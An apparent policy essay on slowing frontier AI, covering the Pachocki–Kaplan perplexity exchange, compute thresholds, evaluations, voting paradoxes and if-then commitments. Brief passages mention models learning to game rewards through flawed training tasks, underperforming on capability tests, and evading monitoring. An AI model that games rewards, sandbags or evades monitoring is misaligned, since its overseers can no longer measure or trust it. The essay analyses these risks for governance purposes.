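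President Trump rejected the idea, arguing that the United States was ahead of China and should stay there because "whoever wins AI, wins" (Hendrix, 2026, *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast*). He objected to slower progress but accepted that the country could have guardrails. Amodei answers that companies can slow down without giving up the American lead, and in a second essay he added that the United States should keep restricting exports to China. Whether a slowdown would preserve that lead depends on how large it is and how well the restrictions work, which a debate about AI safety alone cannot settle.

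On 29 September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026) describes the accord as voluntary. Basu's *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (2026) reports that the accord is one page long and calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and oversight by independent boards. Trump called the accord "morally binding".

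The accord resembled the first step of Amodei's plan but did not slow anyone down. Basu sums up its terms as an instruction to press ahead, with companies policing themselves. Its wording also allowed people with opposing aims to claim it. Amodei signed and called it only "a start", while David Sacks, a Trump adviser on AI, treated the work as finished.

Karpf agreed that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but he objected to the plan because it would let the industry regulate itself. He argued that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. A slowdown agreed by the leading companies could protect their position against newer ones. Amodei gave this suspicion some support by promising that coordinated pacing would not make developers sacrifice "commercial advantage". Amodei's warning may still be true, but his interest in the outcome is a good reason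 to want someone else to set the limits.

In November, Amodei (2026) moved closer to this view in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which proposed principles for federal law. The law would require risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators, limit the speed of AI development to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pace the frontier as a whole. States could still pass stricter laws in most areas, and companies would remain liable for harm caused by carelessness. Amodei still considered stopping or pausing AI development infeasible and undesirable.

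Mowshowitz and Amodei both want AI development to slow down, but they disagree about whether the most careful developer is helping. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) strongly agreed with Amodei about state law and liability but disagreed with the strategy behind his essay. Amodei hopes that a leading AI company can get its rivals to adopt better safety practices. Mowshowitz replied that such a company also drives its rivals to build superintelligence faster, and that even Anthropic's standards are far too low.

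### Perplexity as a yardstick

A speed limit requires a way to measure speed. On 22 November, Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposed that developers use perplexity, a measure of how well a language model predicts text. The model reads a passage one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word, and gives a probability to each possible next token. If *p* is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, and there are *N* tokens, then

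perplexity = exp(−(1/N) Σ ln p)

Suppose a model gives the four tokens in a passage probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25. Their natural logarithms are about −0.693, −1.386, −0.693 and −1.386, which add up to about −4.159. Dividing by four and changing the sign gives 1.040, so the perplexity is exp(1.040), or about 2.83. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing among 2.83 equally likely tokens. A perfect predictor would have a perplexity of 1.

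The figure before the last step, 1.040, is the log-perplexity, which researchers also call the loss. During pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to reduce this loss over a huge amount of text. Pachocki argues that the many techniques developers add afterwards mostly use intelligence that the model gained during pretraining.

OpenAI tests its models on its own unpublished code. Its researchers, quoted in the notes *GPT 4.5*, say this code makes a very good test because a model cannot do well on it from memory. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 had a log-perplexity of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. A later model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. OpenAI expects further "transformative capabilities" between 0.70 and 0.68.

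These seemingly small differences matter because log-perplexity is now falling much faster than before. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), written for the non-profit evaluator METR, analysed the 13 models whose results OpenAI had published. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. A fall from 0.76 to 0.70 would take nearly three years at the older rate and less than five months at the newer one.

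Perplexity has several advantages as a measure. It stays informative even when models get nearly every question right on ordinary tests, as they already do on many. Developers can use it to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, as Kaplan acknowledges. It also captures improvements that a limit on computing power would miss. If a company learns to train an equally good model with half as many chips, it uses less computation, but the model's perplexity stays the same. A commenter quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) preferred perplexity to computing power for this reason, but doubted it was exactly the right measure for pacing.

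Under the proposal, each lab would commit not to pass a common limit, based on loss and other measurements, until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. Eight days later, Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, developed this idea in the company's *People must remain in control of the future* (Downes, 2026). They argued that people should keep building smarter AI but also limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Downes quotes their two principles, that the limits should evolve and that developers should have to demonstrate "sufficient safeguards" before passing each one.

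Downes dismissed this as a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That is too harsh, because a limit that moves only after a company has met a demanding test could still delay it for years. But the two principles do not specify the first limit, the test or who would judge the results, and if each company judged its own safeguards, Downes would be close to right. The proposed measure, perplexity, also does not directly show how smart a model is relative to people, because language models already predict text better than people do.

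### Kaplan's objections

Kaplan replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He thanked Pachocki for sharing data that labs usually keep secret, published Anthropic's own loss curve and offered to work on shared measures. He then listed three drawbacks of basing a limit on loss. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 describes them in some detail in *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026).

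Loss does not measure what a model learns in the second stage of training, when developers use reinforcement learning. In this stage, a model attempts tasks such as solving problems or writing code and gets rewards for doing well. Kaplan compared OpenAI's models on a general capability score. GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss, but o1 scored 142.5 and GPT-4o scored 127. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but also a lower score, 137 against 149. A limit on loss alone could therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 while allowing the more capable o3.

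The second is that companies could easily cheat. According to Kaplan, a developer could change how it trains a model so that the loss looks worse but the model is no weaker. For example, a company might leave a certain type of code out of pretraining and teach it to the model later. A common limit would also require every company to use the same test. *Understanding perplexity in language model evaluation*, an anonymous tutorial, notes that perplexity is most meaningful when models read the same data. OpenAI cannot publish its test code for this purpose, since other companies' models could then learn it. A trusted outside body would probably have to keep the test secret and run it on every company's models.

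The third objection is that a rule restricting only pretraining would lead companies to put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks is more likely to produce models that act against people's intentions. A model can learn to get rewards in ways its developers did not want, especially if the training task has a flaw. Anthropic uses thousands of training tasks and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to recent incidents. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) also reports a point from Anthropic's reply, that labs could use the waiting time to find better training methods and might then make a sudden leap when the limit rose.

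Kaplan's first objection is the best supported, because he could point to models that a loss limit would have ranked wrongly. Pachocki had partly anticipated it by proposing that labs combine loss with other measurements. OpenAI had also noted that perplexity does not improve when a model reasons at length before answering. A limit that covers both stages of training would mostly resolve the third objection.

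The second objection is harder to answer, and it also applies to Kaplan's alternative. He wants labs to track a model's overall capability after training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. A company could make its model underperform on a capability test, or choose a favorable way to estimate how much AI had helped its researchers. Using several measures would make cheating harder, because a company would have to manipulate them all consistently. It would also give companies more to disagree about, since each measure needs its own limit.

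### Whether this counts as deliberation

Pachocki and Kaplan both signed the July request for tools. By December they disagreed about one of the first tools proposed. The July statement had postponed this disagreement, but it also helped start a useful discussion, in which the two went from asking for unspecified tools to comparing a particular measure with data from real models. Kaplan replied twelve days after Pachocki's post, much faster than conference peer review.

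The exchange between Kaplan and Pachocki resembled deliberation in some ways. Both gave reasons that other people could check, and Kaplan responded to Pachocki's actual proposal. The exchange also changed the behavior of at least one company, Anthropic, which published its loss curve in response to OpenAI's. Earlier in the year, Amodei had publicly changed his mind about slowing down, although he credited events more than other people's arguments.

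But by early December neither chief scientist had changed his position on perplexity, and nothing obliged them to continue the discussion. They were writing on their employers' websites, without a neutral chair or a procedure for reaching a conclusion. Their companies also compete with each other and would have to obey any limit the two agreed on. An agreement between them would be closer to a negotiated deal than to a finding by the research community.

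Most of the people with a stake in the outcome, including Chinese developers and the public, had no part in this exchange. Any worldwide limit would have to include Chinese developers, and Amodei had argued that society must have a say and that pacing would give it more time to deliberate. The employees who signed in July had asked the government to support an international effort, but the discussion that followed was between two companies.

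Independent researchers could comment, but they depended on what the companies chose to release. Cotra and Denain had to work with results from a single dataset that only OpenAI could see, and discussed what further data would help them interpret the acceleration. University researchers cannot train frontier models, but they could test Kaplan's second objection on small ones by trying to make the loss worse without making the model less capable. If that turned out to be difficult, Pachocki's proposal would look much better, and people could judge the evidence without relying on either company's claims.

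## Why does agreement about risk not produce agreement on a mechanism?

Pachocki and Kaplan both wanted tools for controlling the pace of AI, but they disagreed about whether a limit on perplexity would work. People who agree about a risk can also disagree about facts, values, who should pay for a mechanism and who should decide on it. More research can settle only some of these disagreements.

### Five sources of disagreement

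The most familiar disagreements are about facts. According to Bristow and colleagues, researchers who study present harms such as discrimination mostly think AI is very unlikely to escape human control in the foreseeable future. Those who work on extinction risk generally expect that people will eventually be able to build AI they cannot control.

Two people who agree on that probability could still have different values. Bristow and colleagues associate work on extinction with utilitarian concern for the greatest number of people, including future generations, and work on present harms with giving priority to people who are already disadvantaged. If a regulator could fund only one new team, a utilitarian might want the team to inspect frontier laboratories, while someone who puts the disadvantaged first might want it to inspect hiring software.

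People can also share facts and values and still doubt that a mechanism works. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of watermarks, hidden signals in AI-generated content that a detection program can find. Many policymakers like watermarks, but it is unclear whether current methods would achieve the policymakers' goals or would still work as AI improves.

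A mechanism puts particular people at a disadvantage. Compulsory tests cost money, and Bristow and colleagues report a suspicion that large companies welcome burdensome rules because smaller competitors can't afford them. A ban on publishing model weights would hurt university researchers who depend on free models. Smaller companies or university researchers could accept that a rule would work and still object to its effect on them.

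Finally, people disagree about who should decide. A researcher might accept a limit from a scientific body but reject the same limit from a government or company executives.

Bristow and colleagues note that people who worry about present harms and people who worry about extinction support many of the same policy proposals. But a law has to specify whom it covers and what they must do, and experts have not agreed on either point.

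### Where to set a compute threshold

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk", meaning serious harm to public health, safety or society as a whole, if its developer used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP) to train it. A floating-point operation is a single step of arithmetic, such as a multiplication. For an ordinary language model, a common estimate is

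training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A model with 100 billion parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens, would need about 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP and fall just below the threshold.

A developer above the threshold must notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, reduce serious risks, report incidents and protect the model from theft. The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can restrict a model's access to the market and fine its developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*.

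Bommasani uses compute thresholds to show how far experts are from consensus. Some experts favour them if governments design them well, some would avoid them, and some would use them only alongside better indicators of risk.

*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) makes the main case for compute thresholds. A developer can estimate compute before training begins, and outsiders such as cloud providers can check the figure without seeing company secrets. Small developers mostly escape the rules because they cannot afford that much computation. Capability tests and risk estimates are better guides to danger, but they are harder to carry out and mostly need a finished model. Heim and Koessler would therefore use compute only to select which models regulators examine, and the examination would determine which safeguards each model needs.

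In *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, Hooker (2024) argues that the relationship between compute and risk is too uncertain and changes too fast to base regulation on compute thresholds. Better data and training methods have let small models overtake large ones. For example, Aya 23, with 8 billion parameters, easily outperforms BLOOM, with 176 billion. Hooker points out that neither the EU nor the United States, which set its threshold at 10²⁶ operations in a 2023 executive order, justified its number. Larger models produce more toxic text and leak more private data, but these problems already appear far below either threshold.

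Heim and Koessler reply that Hooker's paper lacks nuance about what thresholds are for. Their objection is partly fair, because an initial filter can include some harmless models without doing much damage. But a filter fails if it misses dangerous models, and it would miss the small, capable models that Hooker describes.

Both sides would change the threshold over time and add other measures. Hooker would replace the fixed number with one that adjusts automatically to capture a top percentage of each year's models, and would add an index of several other measures. Heim and Koessler want governments to update the threshold, and to add other measures as compute becomes a worse guide to risk. They still disagree about whether compute is good enough for the first stage. That depends on how many small models are dangerous, which is a question of fact, and on how bad it would be to miss one, which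 is partly a question of values.

Events since 2024 have strengthened Hooker's objection. Developers now get better answers by giving a finished model more computation during inference, the stage when it is used. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) warns that this could make a model below the threshold as powerful as one above it, although an older model may not be able to make good use of so much extra computation. A government could not easily fix the problem by adding inference to a model's total computation, because the total would then depend on how someone used the model. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), no existing threshold rule attaches any duty to inference. The paper also cites three other ways to get frontier capabilities while staying below a threshold, including reusing parts of existing models.

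Heim's own published advice has changed, which suggests that evidence can change people's minds on a question this technical. In 2024 Heim and Koessler wanted to count only pretraining, partly because later fine-tuning usually used about 1% as much computation. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2025), which Heim wrote with Erben, Negele and a fourth researcher for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, recommends counting all computation that directly changes the parameters of the released model, with some exceptions. The four did not all endorse every claim, but they acknowledged that the link between pretraining and capability had weakened and that they would probably have given different advice a year earlier.

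Evidence is less helpful for choosing where to set the compute threshold. Erben and colleagues recommend raising it from 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ FLOP so that regulators can focus on the 10 to 20 most advanced models. But the compute used for leading models has been growing four- to fivefold a year, so a tenfold increase would offset only about a year and a half of growth. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) projects that 165 models will exceed 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2028 and 81 will exceed 10²⁶.

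Whether a government should raise or lower a computation threshold over time depends on the purpose of the rule. Developers need less computation each year to reach a given level of capability, so a government that wants to cover every model above that level should lower the threshold. A government that has few inspectors, or that thinks society has adapted to older models, should raise it. Erben and colleagues write that such questions are "difficult to answer from a purely scientific perspective".

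The cost of the rule has also influenced the debate. Bertuzzi (2025) reports in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* that France and Germany pushed for a higher threshold to reduce the burden on local firms. Experts including Yoshua Bengio also supported a revision. A company and a scientist may want the same change for different reasons, and they may disagree when someone proposes a specific threshold.

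Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, argue that the law should cover large AI developers, whatever models they make. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) discusses thresholds based on a developer's revenue or spending and stresses that governments must be able to change any threshold they write into law. A spending threshold would cover a rich company that trains many medium-sized models, but it could miss a small team with an unusually efficient method.

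In the EU, it is at least clear who may decide, because the Commission can change the threshold without a new law. *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (LexisNexis, 2026) reported that an internal note appeared to put a review among the Commission's priorities for the year. In April, however, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that the Commission had not committed to an update, although tens of models would soon pass the old threshold.

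### Which evaluations a law should rely on

Experts have not settled which evaluations meet the AI Act's "state of the art" requirement. Bommasani thinks they could at least try to agree on whether a test measures what it is supposed to, whether it gives consistent results and how much it costs.

A law could require better security only from developers whose AI agents score highly on CyBench, a test of hacking ability, or it could require developers to run CyBench and report the score. A somewhat unreliable test might be good enough for reporting but not for deciding who has to follow expensive rules. So experts could agree about how accurate CyBench is and still disagree about putting it into law.

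They also disagree about what to test. In *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks*, another study for the Joint Research Centre, Vanschoren (2025) argues that high capability does not necessarily mean high risk. A model with unremarkable scores on general tests might still readily help someone attack a computer network. Vanschoren would use both capability tests and safety benchmarks, which are standard tests that directly measure harmful behaviour. A related study, *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk*, proposes measuring how widely people use a model, because a bias matters more when it affects more users.

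Safety benchmarks are less developed than capability tests. Vanschoren cites a survey of 144 sets of safety tests. Many cover only a narrow problem, and many contain questions written by AI models, which can be unreliable. Tests of hacking are fairly mature, while tests of harmful manipulation are at an early stage. Developers could not yet comply with a law that required equally strong evidence about both risks.

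To limit the cost, Vanschoren reserves the most expensive safety tests for models that are very capable or meant for high-risk uses. This weakens the argument for safety benchmarks, which Vanschoren wants partly to catch less capable models with dangerous tendencies. Such a model would escape the expensive tests unless its developer intended it for a high-risk use.

Even people who understood a test perfectly would have to choose a cut-off score. Suppose a cut-off of 60 flags ten harmless models and misses one dangerous model, while a cut-off of 80 flags two harmless models and misses three dangerous ones. Count each false alarm as one unit of harm. Someone who thinks a missed danger is five times as bad as a false alarm would choose 60, because the total harm is 15 instead of 17. Someone who thinks it is three times as bad would choose 80, because the total is 11 instead of 13. They agree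 on every fact about the test, and further research on it would not change either choice.

They would also have to decide who writes the test. Vanschoren describes Meta's cybersecurity evaluations as mature, but Meta also develops models that a regulator might want to test. Developers can train their models on public test questions, so AI Luminate, a set of safety tests from MLCommons, keeps some of its questions private. Developers and regulators then have to trust MLCommons to choose those questions fairly.

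### How sincere opinions can block a decision

Even if each researcher settled all these questions and reported their opinions honestly, the group could still fail to reach a decision because of how those opinions combine. The following examples use invented numbers to show how.

**Overlapping support.** Suppose 70% of researchers support each of three measures: a compute threshold, compulsory evaluations and outside audits. If a different 30% oppose each measure, then 90% oppose at least one, and only 10% support all three. In general, if the shares that support the measures are *p*₁, *p*₂ and *p*₃, the share that supports all of them is at least

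*p*₁ + *p*₂ + *p*₃ − 2

or zero if that is negative. Here the minimum is 0.7 + 0.7 + 0.7 − 2 = 0.1. The maximum is 70%, which happens if the same people support everything.

This matters because the parts of a mechanism often depend on each other, so the researchers can't always vote on each measure separately. If they could, each would pass easily. A threshold has no effect unless developers above it have to do something, such as run an evaluation, and the evaluation is of little use if nobody checks the results.

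Support for a whole list of practices can be much lower than support for each one, and the possible gap grows as the list gets longer. In the 2023 survey by Schuett and colleagues, 98% support for a practice meant that 50 of the 51 respondents agreed with it. If a different person had rejected each of the 50 practices, only one respondent would have supported the whole list. The real overlap was probably much greater, because people who support one safety practice tend to support others, but it can't be calculated from the percentages for each practice.

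A voting cycle could arise if three equally large groups ranked three options: licensing, a compute threshold above which developers must report to a regulator, and publication limits enforced by conferences.

| Group | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Licensing | Threshold | Publication limits |
| B | Threshold | Publication limits | Licensing |
| C | Publication limits | Licensing | Threshold |

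Groups A and C prefer licensing to the threshold, so licensing wins that vote by two to one. The threshold beats publication limits by the same margin, as publication limits do licensing. Whichever mechanism the researchers choose, two-thirds of them would prefer one of the other two.

The French mathematician Condorcet described this problem in 1785. It lets whoever sets the order of the votes decide the outcome. If the chair holds a vote between two options and then puts the winner against the third, the third always wins, so a chair who wants licensing can get it by leaving it out of the first vote.

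In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that changing the voting system does not remove the difficulty. With three or more options, no method can turn every possible set of individual rankings into a consistent group ranking while meeting three modest conditions: it respects unanimous preferences, compares any two options using only how people rank those two, and lets nobody dictate the result.

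Cycles are possible but may not be common. If a large number of people ranked three options at random, a cycle would appear about 9% of the time, and real opinions are usually more structured than random rankings. Overlapping support is probably the more common obstacle for a research community.

**The discursive dilemma.** Suppose three people agree to adopt a mechanism only if the risk is severe and the mechanism works.

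| Person | Is the risk severe? | Does the mechanism work? | Adopt it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ben | Yes | No | No |
| Chloe | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each person is consistent, but the majority accepts both reasons for the mechanism and rejects the mechanism itself. In 2002 the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit proved more generally that no procedure that treats every person alike and every question alike can always turn people's yes-or-no judgments on connected questions into a complete and consistent set of group judgments.

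The three would adopt the mechanism if they voted on the reasons and accepted what follows, but reject it if they voted only on the mechanism. Voting on the reasons makes the group's position easier to explain, but it imposes a mechanism that most members oppose. A conference that surveyed its members on both reasons could accurately report that most thought AI dangerous and most thought audits effective. Yet if a government then required audits, most of the same people might object.

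### Holding out for a better rule

People in these examples report their real opinions, but companies and governments also have reasons to bargain. Each may prefer any common rule to none, but still hold out for the rule that suits it best.

Suppose two hypothetical companies both want a limit on AI development. Company A gets most of its progress from inference, so it prefers a limit on training compute. Company B relies on very large training runs and prefers a limit on test scores. The table shows how much each company values each outcome, again with invented numbers.

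| Outcome | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Limit on training compute | 3 | 1 |
| Limit on test scores | 1 | 3 |
| No common limit | 0 | 0 |

If A accepts B's rule, it gets 1. If A holds out, it gets 3 if B gives in and 0 if B doesn't. When A thinks B will give in with probability *q*, holding out is worth 3*q* on average, so A should hold out whenever *q* is more than one-third. B can reason the same way. If each company thinks the other has an even chance of giving in, both hold out and get nothing, although either rule would have been better for both.

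This problem differs from cheating. Inspectors can make a limit safer to accept by checking that rivals obey it, but that does not help the companies choose a limit. Holding out is also hard to detect, because a company doing it can publish the same technical objections as one that sincerely believes the other measure is flawed, and the objections may be correct in both cases.

People have less reason to compromise when a deadlock leaves them with the outcome they prefer. In the EU, the 10²⁵ threshold stays in force until the Commission changes it, so anyone who likes it can wait, while France and Germany have to persuade the Commission to act. In a country with no rule, delay favours companies that want none.

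### Whether deliberation reduces disagreement

Deliberation cannot remove the burden a rule imposes, but it might make people's preferences easier to combine. In 2003 the political theorists John Dryzek and Christian List argued that discussion can help people agree on what a dispute is about, even if they do not agree on the answer. It can also bring up new options, or show that one question is really several that people can vote on separately.

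Suppose groups A, B and C talk and come to see their choice as mainly about how much control the government should have. Licensing gives it the most, a reporting threshold less, and publication limits at conferences the least. Group C still likes publication limits best, but now puts the threshold second because it gives the government less control than licensing does. The threshold then beats licensing two to one, with support from B and C, and beats publication limits two to one, with support from A and B. The cycle has disappeared, although no group has changed its first choice.

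Political scientists call such preferences single-peaked. The options lie along a line, and each person likes an option less the farther it is from their favourite. The economist Duncan Black showed in 1948 that majority voting does not produce a cycle when everyone's preferences are single-peaked along the same line.

List, Robert Luskin, James Fishkin and Iain McLean tested the idea in a 2013 study of deliberative polls, the format behind Meta's forums with Stanford. They measured the largest share of participants whose rankings fitted a single line, before and after the discussions. This share tended to rise, especially on less prominent issues and among people who seemed to have deliberated more effectively. But participants did not generally come closer to agreeing on the best option.

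The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has pointed out that when people who already lean the same way discuss an issue, they tend to end up with a more extreme version of the view they started with. They hear mostly arguments for their own side, and they want the others to think well of them. In a 2005 experiment in Colorado, Sunstein, David Schkade and Reid Hastie had about 60 people in liberal Boulder and conservative Colorado Springs discuss climate change, affirmative action and same-sex civil unions in small groups. The liberal groups generally became more liberal and the conservative groups more conservative. Views within each group also moved closer together, so members could easily have believed that a consensus was forming.

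These findings are compatible because the discussions had different designs. Deliberative polls mix people with different views and provide moderators and balanced information, while the Colorado groups contained mostly like-minded people. A typical conference workshop is closer to the Colorado groups, since researchers choose which one to attend. A workshop on extinction risk and another on open-weight models could each reach agreement and leave the field more divided. Conference organisers could reduce this danger by assigning volunteers at random to mixed groups.

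The finding about less prominent issues might also apply to researchers. Many already have firm opinions about whether to slow AI development, but probably few have thought hard about which computations should count towards a threshold, so discussion is more likely to organise their preferences on the second question. However, deliberative polls usually survey members of the public whose jobs don't depend on the answer, so their results are a poor guide to how company researchers would behave.

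AI measures may also be hard to arrange along a single line. Someone concerned mainly with government power would put licensing at one end and publication limits at the other, while someone concerned mainly with open research might put publication limits at one end, the reporting threshold at the other, and licensing in between. If many researchers use each line, a cycle can persist no matter how long they discuss the measures. To check whether this happens, conference organizers would have to ask participants for full rankings before and after a debate, because a survey of first choices would not reveal a cycle.

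In the Forecasting Research Institute's eight-week exchange, worried experts and sceptics remained more than a hundredfold apart on the chance of catastrophe, which fits the finding that deliberation does not generally produce agreement. But that result concerned forecasts, and people who cannot agree on a probability might still come to rank the available measures in ways that let a majority choose one. A conference could test this by holding the same debate and asking about measures instead of probabilities.

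## What can be adopted without consensus, and whom does it bind?

A conference can adopt a rule before its members agree on a mechanism, or even on the reasons for one. Suppose some researchers propose that every paper on automated AI research, in which AI systems run experiments or help to build other AI systems, must include a risk assessment. Some colleagues support the rule because they fear recursive self-improvement. Others worry only that such systems produce unreliable results, and others remember the 2020 impact statements and expect another section of filler. The organisers could still adopt some version of the rule. Lawyers, engineers, AI companies and other conferences have each tried a way of adopting rules despite this kind of disagreement.

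### Supporting one measure for different reasons

People who disagree about principles can often agree about a particular case. Sunstein (1995) argued in *Incompletely Theorized Agreements* that people try to settle legal disputes this way. They agree on the result and a modest explanation for it, and when a general principle divides them, they turn to something more specific.

Most public statements on AI instead set out general aims that nobody has to act on. Sunstein (2007) argues in *Incompletely Theorized Agreements in Constitutional Law* that agreeing on abstract phrases such as "freedom of speech" helps people write a constitution together, but that they need agreement on particular practices to live under it.

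Stix and Maas (2021), in *Bridging the Gap*, apply the idea to AI policy, where some experts focus on present harms and others on the long term. They recommend it when a disagreement is unlikely to end soon and a practical problem is urgent. Their main precedent is the Universal Declaration of Human Rights of 1948, whose drafters, from different religious and political traditions, agreed on a list of rights but not on where rights come from. Activists and lawyers with short-term and long-term concerns have already campaigned together for limits on military uses of AI.

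Stix and Maas also think governments listen less to a divided field. In the early 2000s, a public quarrel between the nanotechnologists Eric Drexler and Richard Smalley made their field look deeply split. By contrast, the scientists who opposed anti-missile systems in the 1950s and 1960s agreed on concrete policy goals and helped bring about the 1972 treaty limiting those systems. These few chosen cases make Stix and Maas's view plausible, but they can't show that unity caused the scientists' success.

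To write the proposed rule, the organisers would stop asking why automated research is risky and look for facts that every camp wants to see in a paper. A researcher who fears losing control of AI would want to know what the system could do without human approval. One who worries about security would ask whether it had internet access, and one who doubts the results would ask how many experiments it ran and how many the authors left out. All three could support a half-page section with this information without having to accept one another's fears.

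They might disagree over the first hard case, such as a program that only adjusts the settings of small models. The person who doubts the results would still want the section, while the person who fears losing control might not care. Stix and Maas warn that these agreements are brittle because people who never compared their reasons don't know where their agreement ends. A hasty agreement can also cut short a debate that would have led both sides to prefer a different policy. The worst outcome, they argue, is agreement on a vague principle such as responsible development, which hides the dispute and changes nothing. They advise tying each agreement to a concrete policy.

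### Answering objections without satisfying everyone

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), whose volunteers write many of the internet's technical standards, makes decisions by "rough consensus". It has no formal members, so it could not easily hold a vote even if it wanted to. Resnick (2014), in *On Consensus and Humming in the IETF*, explains how a working group should proceed:

1. The chair asks whether anyone cannot live with a proposal, and why. Asking whether everyone is happy with it would only collect complaints about taste.
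2. The group examines each objection and changes the proposal if the objection is sound and worth the cost of fixing.
3. If the group has considered an objection properly and decided to go ahead anyway, the chair can declare rough consensus and explain the decision to the objector.
4. An objector who still thinks the chair was wrong can appeal.

Chairs sometimes ask each side to hum, to gauge opinion without counting votes. Resnick wants them to use the hum to decide where to start the discussion, never to end it. If five people point out that a design will clog the network and nobody answers them, there is no consensus, even if a hundred others say the design is ready. But an objector cannot block a proposal by recruiting a hundred people who have no new argument. That protection would be useful to a machine-learning conference, since anyone can now use a chatbot to write a hundred comments.

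In 2013 an IETF working group setting standards for video calls in web browsers could not agree which of two video formats, VP8 or H.264, every browser should have to support. A year later it decided to require both. This looks a lot like the "horse-trading" that Resnick condemns, in which each side drops its objection so that both proposals go in. But it gave any two compliant browsers a format in common.

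Rough consensus depends heavily on the chair, who has to judge whether the group has answered an objection. IETF participants have disagreed about what the term means. Earlier IETF rules described it as the group's "dominant view". In *Review of: draft-resnick-on-consensus-05* (2013), a reviewer complained that Resnick was changing the practice while claiming to clarify it. Resnick acknowledged the change and admitted that many IETF decisions had become indistinguishable from votes.

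A conference that used this procedure could appoint a chair and post the draft rule on OpenReview. If a theorist objected that the rule would cover mathematical proofs about learning, the chair could limit it to papers that describe a working system. Someone else might object to the extra work. If the group decided the information was worth half a page, the chair could record that answer and proceed.

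The procedure would help much less with a researcher who thinks conferences should not judge social risks. IETF engineers mostly share the aim of making different systems work together, and they can test a design by building it. No test would settle whether conferences should judge social risks, so a chair who declared this objection "answered" would be choosing between values.

### Agreeing in advance on a trigger

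People who disagree about when AI will become dangerous can still agree on what to do if it does. An if-then commitment is a promise that if a model has a certain capability, its developer will delay it until certain safeguards are in place. Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea in 2023, explains it in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). Like the automatic rules that Bengio and colleagues proposed in 2024, such a promise requires little of sceptics beyond the testing.

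In Karnofsky's main example, the trigger is a model that can guide a malicious person through making and releasing a catastrophic chemical or biological weapon. He imagines someone with a college education, $50,000 and six months but no relevant expertise, and suggests counting the model as dangerous if it gives that person more than, for instance, a 10% chance of success. The developer could then offer the model only in settings where a determined user would reliably fail to get such advice, and would have to protect the weights well enough that terrorists would be very unlikely to obtain them. A developer that could not do both should not even store the model.

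Nobody can run the real experiment, so developers mostly use easier tests, such as questions about biology. A model that fails these tests is probably far from the trigger, but one that passes might still be harmless. Karnofsky therefore recommends starting safeguards early, when the tests suggest the trigger is near. Karnofsky (2024) followed this up in December with a discussion of possible triggers.

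The best evidence that such commitments work comes from May 2025, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter protections against theft and misuse. Anthropic applied them because it could no longer rule out that the model had crossed its threshold for chemical and biological weapons. It did not wait to establish that the model had crossed it, which is how a buffer should work.

The promises have changed often. Anthropic (2026) calls its Responsible Scaling Policy a "voluntary framework". It first published the policy in September 2023, and put three new versions into effect between 29 April and 8 July 2026. It publishes each version with the changes marked, so outsiders can see whether it has weakened a promise, but they can't prevent it from doing so. OpenAI's 2025 policy allows it to relax some requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.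 Karnofsky had suggested escape clauses of this kind so that careful companies would not lose to careless ones. But each company may cite another's behaviour as an excuse to relax its own requirements.

One of Anthropic's thresholds is met when AI has doubled the pace at which AI capabilities improve. According to Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, the company told American financial regulators on 10 November 2026 that it had met this threshold "based on what we expect from future models". A day earlier, it had published an assessment of its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, and concluded, with some uncertainty, that the model did not meet the threshold. Zinner points out that the two statements can both be true, because the assessment concerns a single model and the statement to regulators concerns the company's overall progress.

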